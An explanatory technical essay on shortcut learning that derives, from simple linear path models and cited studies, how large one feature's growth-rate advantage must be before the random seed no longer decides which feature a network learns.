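# How Large a Feature's Advantage Must Be Before the Random Seed Stops Deciding What a Neural Network Learns

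## What decides which of two features a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by giving it examples with known answers and adjusting the weights step by step until its outputs match those answers. There is usually more than one way to get the examples right, and the network may learn any of them. People notice the difference only when new inputs stop resembling the training examples. Researchers call this shortcut learning when a classifier relies on an easy cue that later fails, and goal misgeneralization when an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

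Suppose every training image shows either a red square, which belongs to class A, or a blue circle, which belongs to class B. A network can sort these images perfectly by either colour or shape. If it is then shown a blue square, a network that sorts by colour puts it in class B and one that sorts by shape puts it in class A, even though both had the same training scores. Which feature a network learns depends partly on the features themselves and partly on random numbers drawn before and during training. If one feature is strong enough relative to the other, the random numbers should no longer affect which one the network learns.

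### What makes a feature strong

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a feature as a function that assigns a value to each input. They call a feature task-relevant if it takes exactly as many distinct values as there are classes. In their example, a set of coloured handwritten digits in two classes, the colour feature is 0 for red and 1 for green, and the digit feature is 0 for digits below five and 1 for the others. Colour and shape both meet this definition in the images of squares and circles.

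The *predictivity* of a feature is how often the feature alone gives the right answer on the training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines it as ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)), where y is the right answer, coded +1 or −1, and z is a number whose sign is the answer the feature gives. With two equally common classes, a useless feature has ρ = 0.5 and a perfect one has ρ = 1. Colour and shape both have ρ = 1 in the example, so we cannot tell from predictivity which of them the network will use.

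Hermann and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. They vary it through amplification and nesting. Amplification makes the feature's signal larger, for instance by giving the object more pixels. Nesting applies layers of nonlinear transformation to the feature that the network has to undo. A network can read colour almost directly from the pixel values but must combine many pixels to detect shape, so one would expect colour to be more available. However, a faint tint on a large, crisp outline could reverse this.

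Two features are *redundant* if they are right on the same training examples, so that using one leaves little for the other to explain. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) includes training sets in which shape and colour each predict the label perfectly, and *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) extends the idea to several equally valid cues. Equally predictive features need not be redundant. Suppose two features are each right on 90% of examples. If they are wrong on the same 10%, the second adds nothing to the first. If they are never wrong on the same example, a network that averages them is exactly right whenever they agree. Its mean squared error is 0.20, against 0.36 for the best use of either feature alone, so training favours keeping both. The random seed can influence which feature the network learns most when the features are redundant.

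### How gradient descent strengthens a feature

Gradient descent is the standard training method: it computes, for each weight, which small change would reduce the error on the training examples, and makes that change. The simplest model that shows its effect on a feature is a path of two weights. The feature arrives as a number x, a first weight a passes it to a hidden unit, a second weight b passes it on to the output, and the output is a·b·x. For the mean squared error (with a factor of one half), and with small steps treated as continuous time, the two weights change as

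da/dt = b·(E[xy] − ab·E[x²])

db/dt = a·(E[xy] − ab·E[x²])

where E stands for the average over the training examples. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived equations of this form for inputs scaled so that E[x²] = 1.

At the start ab is tiny, so the second term in each bracket is negligible. The remaining term, E[xy], is the average product of feature and answer. It is the *growth rate* s, which sets how fast the network's use of the feature grows early in training. The two weights converge because their difference shrinks while their sum grows. Once both are close to a common size u, the equations reduce to du/dt = s·u, so u grows exponentially as u(t) = u(0)·e^(st). Growth stops when ab·E[x²] reaches E[xy], at which point the path has explained as much of the answer as it can.

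With two layers, each weight's speed depends on the size of the other, so the starting weight multiplies all later growth. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a rich-get-richer property and contrast it with a model that has one weight per feature and no hidden layer. In that model, the weight's initial speed does not depend on its size, so a smaller starting weight puts a feature at almost no disadvantage.

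The growth rate combines the two properties from before. Let the feature take the value +c or −c, where c is the size of its signal and stands for availability in this small model. Then

s = c·(2ρ − 1).

Suppose that shape is always right (ρ = 1) with a signal of size 1, and that colour is right on 90% of the images (ρ = 0.8) with a signal of size 1.2. Shape then grows at rate s₁ = 1 and colour at rate s₂ = 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The *advantage* δ is the relative difference between the faster and slower rates, s₁/s₂ − 1, which here is about 4%. The two features are in a *near-tie*, even though colour is wrong on a tenth of the images, because colour is easier to extract. This calculation describes only early training. Some error remains on the images where colour is wrong, however strongly the network uses colour, and that error keeps strengthening shape. Real networks also have no single signal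 size c that can be read off the image, so s has to be measured.

### Why training starts from random weights

Setting all the starting weights to the same value could keep them from tilting the outcome, but if that value is zero, the network never learns. In the equations above, a changes in proportion to b and b changes in proportion to a, so both stay at zero. Saxe and colleagues describe this as an unstable fixed point, so any small nonzero weights move away from it.

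Equal nonzero weights fail for a different reason. If all the units of a hidden layer start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same output and receive the same correction, so they stay identical throughout training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the layer then behaves as though it had a single unit. The units must differ for one to respond to colour and another to the corner of a square. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives perhaps the simplest remedy, which is to draw each weight independently from a probability distribution. The typical size of the draws is the initialization scale σ.

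Sources of chance other than random weights can also separate the units. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, 2020) lists several, including dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and the rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor adds numbers in a varying order. A developer can choose where the randomness enters, but separating the units requires some randomness.

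The random draw gives each feature's path a different starting size. Suppose colour's path starts at 0.002 and shape's at 0.001, colour grows at rate 1, and growth is approximately exponential until a path reaches size 1. Colour then needs ln 500 ≈ 6.2 units of time. If shape grows 4% faster, it needs ln 1000 / 1.04 ≈ 6.6 units and arrives second, despite being the stronger feature. If it grows 20% faster, it needs about 5.8 units and arrives first. The break-even advantage is about 11% for this draw and varies between draws. The order matters because the features are redundant, so the path that grows first uses up the error that would have driven the other. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) describes this effect between single neurons.

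A computer makes random draws with a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same draws. Training involves at least two kinds of draw. The *weight seed* sets the starting weights, and the *data seed* sets the order of the training examples. The order matters because each step of gradient descent normally uses a small batch, in which the average of xy is somewhat above or below s. Chance can therefore favour colour in the first hundred steps and shape in the next. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) distinguishes the two seeds as the "train seed" and "data seed".

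*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) adds a third seed, for the random alterations developers often apply to training images, and notes that repeated runs give the same network once all three seeds are fixed. This holds only if the arithmetic is deterministic. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) points out that some widely used software libraries vary their low-level operations from run to run for speed. Developers can turn this variation off, which makes the software slower, but they can't control it with a seed. Seed numbers are also arbitrary, so the result with seed 7 doesn't help predict the result with seed 8, or with seed 7 in a network of another size.

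### The flip curve

To tell which feature a trained network uses, we test it on images where the features disagree, here blue squares and red circles. If the network sorts most of them by shape, shape wins the run; otherwise colour wins. The *flip probability* is the share of seeds on which the feature with the smaller growth rate wins, measured by training on many seeds with the architecture, data and all training settings fixed.

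The flip probability can be plotted against the advantage δ. At δ = 0 the two features grow equally fast. If their starting weights also come from the same distribution and nothing else in the set-up favours either, the features are interchangeable, so each wins on half the seeds and the curve starts at 50%. As δ grows the curve falls, because fewer draws give the slower feature a head start large enough to hold. The *required advantage* is the value of δ at which the curve crosses 1%. This threshold is a convention, and a developer for whom a flip would be very harmful can use a lower one.

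If the curve is steep, a feature that grows 5% faster may win on nearly every seed, while on a shallow curve a feature that grows 50% faster may still lose one run in ten. Both are possible because, as the worked race above shows, the outcome depends on how uneven the starting sizes are and how long the growth lasts, as well as on δ. Each combination of network, data and training settings therefore has its own curve, and a number taken from one is of little use for predicting another until we know what changes the curve.

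### Averages and single runs

Researchers usually report a mean over several seeds, which can completely hide the seed's effect on which feature a network learns. Suppose 100 networks are trained on an exact tie between shape and colour, and 50 of them sort every blue square and red circle by shape while the other 50 sort every one by colour. On average, the networks sort 50% of these images by shape. The mean would also be 50% if every network gave the two features equal weight and sorted half of the images by shape and half by colour. A reader who sees only the mean will probably assume that each network uses both features, even when none does.

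Plotting the individual runs separates the cases, because the first group forms a pile at each end and the second forms one pile in the middle. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studies runs that either acquire a skill or fail to, and it separates the share of runs that succeed from the average performance among those that do. The flip probability is likewise a share of runs, and a handful of runs will not estimate it well. When two features are exactly tied, three seeds all agree a quarter of the time, so a developer who saw all three networks use shape could easily conclude, mistakenly, that shape was the stronger feature.

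Large models are rarely trained even three times because, as Zhao and colleagues note, training them on many seeds costs too much. Studies of how performance changes with size usually plot one run for each size. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) distinguishes an artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it. Tests on a finished model provide evidence about that artifact, but the flip probability is a property of the procedure, and one run gives only a single draw from it. The seed can also decide what agents learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in simple mazes and found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape.

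A developer who trains a network once can still find out which feature it uses, if someone thinks to test it on blue squares. If it uses the wrong feature, the developer can retrain or repair it. Even if it uses the right one, that may have been luck, and the next version, trained with the same set-up but a new seed, may use the other feature. To know the odds before training, the developer needs to know how large an advantage the training data give the intended feature and how large an advantage the training set-up requires. The required advantage usually has to be estimated from networks small enough to train hundreds of times.

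## Measuring one feature's advantage over another

To estimate the advantage δ before training, a developer needs two numbers for each feature, its predictivity and its availability. Predictivity can be measured without a network. The developer takes a sample of training images, writes down the answers that colour alone and shape alone would give, and counts how often each is correct. With 1,000 images and a true predictivity of 90%, the estimate is typically off by about one percentage point. Availability is harder to measure because it depends on the image and the network together. It can also outweigh a clear difference in predictivity.

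### Amplifying the less predictive feature

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set both quantities. Each example starts as two numbers, z_s for a shortcut feature and z_c for a core feature, whose signs are the features' answers. For an example whose right answer is y (+1 or −1), they drew each number from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation 1. A feature with predictivity ρ has μ = √2·erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1), where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. They kept the core feature right 90% of the time (μ = 1.282) and varied the shortcut between chance and 90%. At 85%, the shortcut's μ is 1.036. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so the features tend to be wrong on the same examples.

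They control availability when they turn the two numbers into an input. They multiply each number by an amplification α, place the result along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the two vectors. Only the ratio α_s/α_c matters, and they set it to 1 or more so that the shortcut is at least as available as the other feature.

Some use of the shortcut is legitimate here, since it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which they find by linear discriminant analysis. They classify 900 test points, spread evenly over a grid of z_s and z_c values, and compute

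reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

where ŷ is the classifier's answer, coded +1 or −1. A classifier that follows only the shortcut scores +1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

When the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier, computed from the means and the correlation, gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. It is right on about 90.7% of examples, against 90% for the core feature alone, so the shortcut is nearly redundant. Amplification changes none of this, because a classifier can divide it out. The optimal reliance is about −0.67, so a network could have a shortcut bias of 0.5 and still use the core feature more. The shortcut wins, in the sense used for the flip probability, only if reliance is above zero,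 so a positive bias alone is not enough.

Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units with the ReLU activation (a unit outputs its input if positive, and zero otherwise). They trained ten networks per setting, each from a new random seed, and reported the average. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was the less predictive feature. The pattern held when they changed the correlation between the features from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8.

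The bias also depended on the network's depth and activation function. At 64-fold amplification and 85% predictivity, it rose with the number of layers. The activation functions were compared with both features at 90% predictivity, the shortcut amplified 32-fold, and the starting weights and data held fixed. Networks with ReLU or tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) showed a larger bias than networks with linear units, which apply no nonlinear function. Nesting, the other way of making a feature less available, also had an effect in the expected direction, though that result was averaged over only three runs.

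The result carried over to images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions, used the colour of each to encode the value of one feature, and trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. As they enlarged the circle, the bias towards it grew, although both objects were equally predictive. With the circle at four times the square's area, the bias persisted even when the circle was less predictive. In photographs of birds, where the species predicted the label correctly 99% of the time and the background did so less often, the networks were again more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, made them rely more on the bird. But α can't be measured in a photograph, so these results show the direction of the effect but not its size.

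### How large the advantage was in these experiments

For features like these, the growth rate s = E[xy] is simply αμ. At 64-fold amplification and 85% against 90% predictivity, the ratio of the growth rates is therefore

64 × 1.036 / 1.282 ≈ 52

in favour of the shortcut. The whole difference in predictivity takes 64 down only to 52. An amplification of 1.282/1.036 ≈ 1.24 would have been enough to cancel it.

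The growth rate understates the shortcut's lead here, because an amplified feature also needs smaller weights to reach the point where growth stops. If we treat each feature separately, the shortcut's weights have to reach only about 0.09, compared with about 0.70 for the core feature, and the shortcut path grows 52 times faster. A deep ReLU network will not follow this simple model closely, but the calculation explains why a 5-point deficit in predictivity made little difference.

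A ratio of 52 to 1 is far from a near-tie. It shows that availability can override predictivity, but a developer can't use it to predict what happens at an advantage of 5% or 20%. The reported biases are averages over ten runs, so they don't give a flip probability either.

### Why a linear network escapes the bias

Hermann and colleagues use the *neural tangent kernel* to explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks. This kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how much a small training step on input x changes the network's output on input x′. In very wide networks, K hardly changes during training (the lazy regime, covered in a later section). Training then strengthens each of K's eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output, independently of the others, so the eigenfunctions describe what the network learns.

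For a linear network, assuming the data has little spread around each class mean, they find that K has a single eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. They then change the availability of one feature slightly and measure how much the learned function changes shape. With only one eigenfunction, the change just multiplies the function by a constant, so the linear network is equally insensitive to both features. The ReLU kernel, in a quadratic approximation, has two eigenfunctions, and a change in availability alters their proportions and therefore the function's shape. The ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 exactly when α₁μ₁ > α₂μ₂. The product αᵢμᵢ is also the growth rate in the path model.

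Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of small spread because real data sets are spread out. They show that in linear networks, a feature's influence after training depends on how common the feature is in the data only because of this spread. If the spread were very small, making a shortcut more common would not change its final influence.

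The linear result also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require a kernel. A linear network can compute only linear functions, and in this data the linear function with the smallest squared error is the optimal classifier, whatever the amplification. The network may learn the shortcut first, but the remaining error then moves the weights towards the optimum if training lasts long enough. A ReLU network can also reduce that error by bending its decision boundary around individual examples, which probably leaves less error to drive learning of the core feature. A linear network moves away from the shortcut only if using the core feature can reduce the remaining error. If the two features are exactly redundant, every mixture of them fits the training data equally well, so training doesn't move the network away from the one it learned first.

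### Reading availability from an untrained network

One way to measure how available features like colour and shape are is to test the network before training it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen fed images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures through untrained networks. They froze the weights and trained a single linear layer to read each feature from the internal activations. That layer's accuracy is the feature's *decodability*. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet (an early image network), followed by shape and then texture, both well above chance.

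They then trained AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50 on images in which two of the features each predicted the label perfectly. In both networks, colour beat shape and shape beat texture, as the features' ranking in the untrained networks had predicted. Training sometimes made the losing feature harder to decode. But they fixed the starting weights in these image experiments and varied the data split, so the agreement is little evidence about the seed's effect.

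Hermann and Lampinen also compared a difficult feature with an easy one. Their inputs were 32 binary digits. The first 16 held a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 held an exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. The exclusive-or predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the easy feature once that feature was correct 80% of the time. The formula s = c·(2ρ − 1) can't be applied to the exclusive-or, because no single input digit correlates with it. The exclusive-or's early growth depends on what the hidden layers happen to compute, and it could not be decoded above chance from the untrained network.

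One of their curves shows that early growth does not always predict the final outcome. When the easy feature was right only 65% of the time, the network still learned it first, but used it less as it learned the exclusive-or. An early lead decides the outcome only if it leaves too little error to drive learning of the other feature.

Decodability is a limited measure of δ because it stops at 100%, and two features that a linear layer reads perfectly may still differ in how quickly a network learns to use them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a finer measure. They train the added layer on growing portions of the data and add up the bits needed to transmit the labels of each next portion given the layer's predictions. The total is smaller for a feature that the layer learns from few examples, even if every feature eventually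 reaches the same accuracy. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, calls this quantity extractability and treats it as a predictor of shortcut use. Consistent with this, *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes an earlier finding that the amount of further training a language model needed before it relied on the relevant feature was related to how easily that feature could be extracted compared with the spurious one.

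The simplest measure may be the time a network takes to learn each feature on its own. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) compares the number of passes over the data that networks needed to learn each cue separately. Abstract symbols took by far the longest, and the other cues all took fewer than 100 passes. The networks used the low-level cue when abstract and low-level cues were equally present.

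### Does the ranking depend on the network?

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* comes closest to supporting the view that availability depends only on the feature, so that one measurement would serve every architecture. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network, a 20-layer ResNet and a Vision Transformer, with ten random initializations each, on small images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. The test images had three classes and mixed the cues freely, so a network that followed only colour would score 100% when the labels followed colour and 33.3% when they followed any other cue. The feed-forward network and the transformer came very close to these scores. The ResNet also favoured colour but picked up some scale, shape and orientation. When the researchers left colour out, scale became the favoured cue.

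Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a cue, and argue that far more settings of the weights implement a simple cue than a complex one. On that account the ranking comes from the cues and not from the architecture. The spread across the ten initializations was small, which fits. (Even ten agreeing runs are compatible with a flip probability as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence, so they can't establish one below 1%.)

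I think the two bodies of evidence are consistent if we separate the order of the features from the distance between them. Colour came before shape in every architecture that either group tried, but the distance varied. The ResNet relied less exclusively on colour than the transformer did, and Hermann and colleagues could change the bias by adding layers or swapping the activation function. The gap between colour and shape is wide enough for the order to survive such changes, but a modest change in distance could reverse the order of two nearly tied features. Because δ is a distance, it could also vary with the architecture.

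### Two measures proposed in 2026

Lim and colleagues turn the neural tangent kernel into a measurement for real data. They list the training images, write the answer that a feature gives on each one as a vector g of +1s and −1s, and compute the matrix K of kernel values for every pair of images. The availability of the feature is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of K. The value is high when g lines up with the eigenvectors of K that have the largest eigenvalues, and for squared error in the lazy regime those are the directions that the network learns fastest. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, they found higher availability for the shortcut answers than for the correct ones, using 500 training images and a ResNet-18 already trained on other images. When they enlarged a shortcut patch in the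 corner of digit images from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, its availability rose.

Getting the growth rate of the two-weight path from the formula's speed takes a conversion. For that path K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)·x·x′, so a feature with signal size c has an availability proportional to c² and a growth rate proportional to c. If colour has 1.44 times the availability of shape, its estimated growth advantage is √1.44 = 1.2. This conversion comes from the simple model and assumes that both features start from weights of the same size. Averaging A over several weight seeds helps to make that true.

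The measure has a more serious problem when the features are redundant. If colour and shape give the same answer on every training image, their vectors g are identical, and A is the same for both in any network. So the measure works only on images where the features give different answers. Lim and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that availability may miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the correct answer. They also had to find the shortcut answers by manually inspecting trained networks' predictions.

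Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory instead. They treat each training example as a player that can push the weights towards either a core or a shortcut part of the network. A push that reduces the example's error becomes more common in the next round. They measure shortcut bias with pairs of images. For pairs that differ in colour but not in digit class, they compare how often the network gives both images the same answer with how often it should. They do the same for pairs that differ in digit class but not in colour, and the bias is half the difference between the two scores. This measure needs no optimal classifier for comparison, but it describes a network only after training.

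Before training, they measure each feature by the share of the variation in the raw images that it explains. In their coloured digits, where colour matched the class on 90% of images, colour explained 25.43% and digit class 16.61%. These figures may not convert reliably into δ. The square root of their ratio is 1.24, and multiplying by colour's 2ρ − 1 = 0.8 gives 0.99, which would mean an almost perfect tie.

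That tie is an artefact of the correlation between colour and digit class. The average image of the digits 0 to 4 is mostly red and that of the digits 5 to 9 mostly green, so the digit classes differ in colour too. With 90% agreement, colour alone would give the digit class 0.8² × 25.43% ≈ 16.3%, nearly all of its 16.61%. If the two contributions point in unrelated directions in pixel space, separating them leaves about 25.1% for colour and 0.6% for the digits themselves. The estimated growth rate is then more than five times higher for colour, which fits much better with the networks learning colour first.

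Li and colleagues also found that batch size affects which feature a network learns. The network's gradients still separated images by colour after training on all the data at once, but separated them by digit class after training on batches of 128. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. They attribute the difference to the randomness of small batches, but their theory assumes that separate parts of the network already serve the two features, and they describe its match to real batch training as approximate. A variance computed from pixels is the same for both ways of training, so it cannot predict which feature the network ends up using.

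### A procedure for estimating δ

These results suggest measuring the growth rate in the network itself, one feature at a time, on images where the features are independent. The procedure below does this with many short runs.

1. List the candidate features and count the predictivity ρ of each on the training data.
2. Make a set of images in which the features vary independently, with as many blue squares as red ones.
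3. Label one copy of the set by colour and another by shape. Train the intended network on each copy from several seeds, with the starting weights, learning rate and batch size planned for the real run.
4. Stop each run when the network's output reaches a small fixed correlation with the label, say 0.1, and record the number of steps.
5. Take the inverse of the average number of steps as the growth rate at full predictivity, multiply it by 2ρ − 1, and compute δ from the two results.

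Suppose the networks need 400 steps to learn colour and 480 to learn shape when both are fully predictive, so colour is 1.2 times faster. If colour is right on 90% of the real training images and shape on all of them, the correction puts shape about 4% ahead, which is the near-tie from the earlier example. Step 5 relies on the path model, in which the time to reach a small fixed level is close to inversely proportional to s. The factor 2ρ − 1 also assumes that colour's errors are random. If colour is wrong only on large squares, for example, a network can learn the exception, and the factor no longer applies.

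The number of seeds needed depends on how small an advantage the developer wants to detect. If the step counts vary by 10% from seed to seed, it takes about 32 runs per feature to estimate δ to within ±5 percentage points. Detecting a 4% advantage would take more. These runs take little compute because they stop early. Before these runs, the developer can use a kernel calculation on a few hundred images to rule out pairs of features that are far from tied. The next section gives the formula for converting δ into a flip probability.

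The procedure can compare only the features on the list. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces with age, gender and ethnicity as equally valid cues, none of the three fully explained how well the networks did on images like the training ones, and they suspect the networks also used an unlabelled cue. A network could likewise learn an unlisted feature instead of either feature whose δ the developer has measured.

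The other weak point is that availability depends on the architecture and on any earlier training. Hermann and colleagues found that pretraining on a large image collection changed how much background manipulations affected a network. A δ measured in one network can therefore be badly wrong for another, and the error may be systematic. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, bias towards the more available feature grew with depth, so a developer who measures δ in a shallow network and then trains a deep one will probably underestimate that feature's advantage.

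## Calculating the required advantage in a two-feature network

The short runs at the end of the previous section give an estimate of δ. To turn it into a flip probability, we need a network simple enough to solve, so we use a linear one with a separate path for each of the two features. We derive the formulas for the flip probability and the required advantage from this network. They are not published results, and realistic networks can differ widely from them.

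### Two paths that share one error

Let x₁ be the signal of the feature with the larger growth rate and x₂ the signal of the other. Each has its own pair of weights, so the output is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. For now, scale both signals so that their average square is 1, and write r = E[x₁x₂] for their correlation. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

da₁/dt = b₁·(s₁ − a₁b₁ − r·a₂b₂)

and the same equation for b₁ with a₁ in front of the bracket. Swapping the indices gives the equations for path 2. The term a₁b₁ in the bracket is what path 1 already explains, and r·a₂b₂ is the part of path 1's work that path 2 has already done. Both terms are negligible at the start, so each path grows at its own rate as if the other did not exist.

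A single path has an exact solution. If a and b are equal and w = ab, then dw/dt = 2w(s − w), and

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w(0) − 1)·e^(−2st)).

This is an S-shaped curve. With s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.001, w needs 5.8 units of time to reach a tenth of its final value and only 2.2 more to reach nine tenths. Saxe and colleagues found exact solutions for deep linear networks and saw the same long plateaus followed by rapid transitions in simulations of nonlinear networks. The curve depends on the hidden layer. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a theory of how ReLU networks learn features, notes that a deep linear network can still represent only linear functions, but that adding one hidden layer dramatically changes how it learns. During the long plateau, the faster feature has time to overtake a slower one that started ahead.

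### From starting weights to a flip probability

As in the race worked out in the first section, path i starts with weights of a common size uᵢ(0), grows exponentially at rate sᵢ and reaches size 1 at time

tᵢ = ln(1/uᵢ(0)) / sᵢ.

The slower feature wins if t₂ < t₁. Since s₁ = (1 + δ)·s₂, that happens when

u₁(0) < u₂(0)^(1+δ) = u₂(0)·u₂(0)^δ.

The starting size u₂(0) is roughly σ, and its exact value matters little when raised to a small power δ, so we can replace u₂(0)^δ with σ^δ. A flip then occurs when u₁(0)/u₂(0) < σ^δ. The faster feature gains a factor of 1/σ^δ on the slower one during the growth phase, so it loses only if it started behind by more than that factor.

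How often that happens depends on the distribution of the starting sizes. Suppose both come from the same Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and plot the pair as a point in the plane, with the slower feature's size on the horizontal axis and the faster one's on the vertical. Two independent Gaussian draws are equally likely to point in any direction, so the angle above the horizontal axis is uniform between 0° and 90°. A flip occurs when the angle is below arctan(σ^δ). Therefore

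flip probability ≈ (2/π)·arctan(σ^δ).

At δ = 0, the critical angle is 45° and each feature wins on half of the seeds. At δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the faster feature gains on the slower one by a factor of only 1.6, and the slower one still wins on 36% of seeds. At the same δ, reducing σ to 10⁻⁶ raises that factor to 4, and the slower feature wins on 16% of seeds.

Solving the formula for a flip probability of 1% gives a critical angle of 0.9°, at which one starting size is about 64 times the other. The faster feature has to make up a 64-fold deficit, so

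required advantage ≈ ln 64 / ln(1/σ) ≈ 4.15 / ln(1/σ).

The required advantage is 0.90 for σ = 0.01 and 0.30 for σ = 10⁻⁶. At σ = 0.01, a feature therefore has to grow nearly twice as fast as its competitor to win on 99 seeds out of 100. If only one flip in a thousand is acceptable, 6.46 replaces 4.15, and the required advantages become 1.40 and 0.47. Because σ enters through its logarithm, halving the required advantage means squaring σ. A 10% advantage would keep flips to 1% only if the starting weights were around 10⁻¹⁸.

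The formula also shows how precisely δ must be measured. Suppose a developer measures δ = 0.30 to within five percentage points and uses σ = 10⁻⁶. The flip probability then lies between 0.5% and 2%. This range rules out a near-tie but is too wide to determine whether the feature meets the 1% standard.

The results change little if the starting weights are uniform between −σ and σ instead of Gaussian. The slower feature then starts at least 50 times larger than the faster one on 1% of draws, and the required advantages fall slightly, to 0.85 and 0.28. A distribution that never produces values close to zero would lower them much further, because most flips at a large δ come from seeds that give the faster feature unusually small starting weights.

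### Does the race survive when the paths meet?

The derivation assumes that each path grows to size 1 independently, but in the actual equations the leading path reduces the error that drives both. For two perfectly predictive features, this interaction does not change which path wins.

Let x₁ = c₁y and x₂ = c₂y, where y is the right answer and c₁ and c₂ are the sizes of the signals. Both features always predict y correctly, so the growth rates are s₁ = c₁ and s₂ = c₂. The network's error is y times the fraction e = 1 − c₁a₁b₁ − c₂a₂b₂, and the sum aᵢ + bᵢ grows at rate cᵢ·e. As e shrinks, both paths slow down by the same factor, so the order in which they reach a given size can't change.

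Training ends when the two contributions add up to 1, so the winner is the feature that contributes more than half. For signals of size about 1, a path contributes half when its weights reach about 0.7, rather than 1. The starting size is also smaller, because only the sum a + b grows. This makes u(0) equal to |a(0) + b(0)|/2, which is typically about 0.7σ for independent weights of size σ. The two factors of 0.7 cancel, so σ in the formula is the size of the individual weights. Solving the redundant case numerically, without approximating the exponent, gives required advantages of 0.87 and 0.29 instead of 0.90 and 0.30.

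So the simple formula identifies the winning feature well in this network, but it does not give the margin. The next section covers whether the winner ends up with nearly all of the output or only a little over half.

### Deeper paths

Add a third weight to each path and the race changes in kind. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the others, so in a path of q equal weights

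du/dt = s·u^(q−1).

The exponent q is the *growth order*, and depth is not the only way to raise it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks and defines the order of a single neuron as the leading power with which its influence on the error grows when its weights are small. A linear neuron has order 2. A neuron that squares its input has order 3, because its input weights count twice and its output weight once. The simplest linear kind of attention head also has order 3, because it multiplies three sets of weights (query, key and value). A small transformer may therefore follow the third-order law even if it has few layers.

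For q of 3 or more, the time to reach size 1 is

t = (u(0)^(−(q−2)) − 1) / ((q − 2)·s),

which matches the activation threshold that Kunin and colleagues derive for a neuron whose direction has settled. For small starting weights the −1 is negligible, and feature 1 wins if

s₁/s₂ > (u₂(0)/u₁(0))^(q−2).

Multiplying both starting sizes by the same number doesn't change this condition, so it doesn't depend on σ. With two layers, a path takes as long to double from 10⁻⁶ as from 10⁻², so a smaller start gives the faster feature more doublings in which to gain. With three layers, the first doubling takes half the total time. A smaller start lengthens the total time by the same factor for both features, and the first few doublings almost entirely determine the ratio of the two times.

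With Gaussian starting sizes, the flip probability becomes (2/π)·arctan((s₂/s₁)^(1/(q−2))).

| Advantage δ | q = 2, σ = 0.01 | q = 2, σ = 10⁻⁶ | q = 3, any small σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43% | 30% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 16% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 4% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.06% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 0.6% | below 0.001% | 30% |

For a 1% flip rate, the growth rates must differ 64-fold at q = 3 and by a factor of 64², or about 4,000, at q = 4. A developer who measured δ = 0.3 and assumed q = 2 with σ = 10⁻⁶ would expect a 1% flip rate, but would see 42% if q were actually 3.

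I would not take the figure of 64 as typical of three-layer networks, because it assumes one neuron per path and a single Gaussian draw for the path's starting size. The single draw is accurate for q = 2, where only the sum of the two weights grows. But a three-layer path with three independently drawn weights is very slow mainly when all three are small, which is much rarer. If the three weights evened out immediately, so that only their combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) mattered, the required ratio would be about 5.4. The true figure is probably higher, because on half of the draws the product of the three weights has the wrong sign, and training has to reverse it before the path can help. Having many neurons per feature narrows the spread of starting sizes further, as the section on width explains. σ still cancels under all of these changes.

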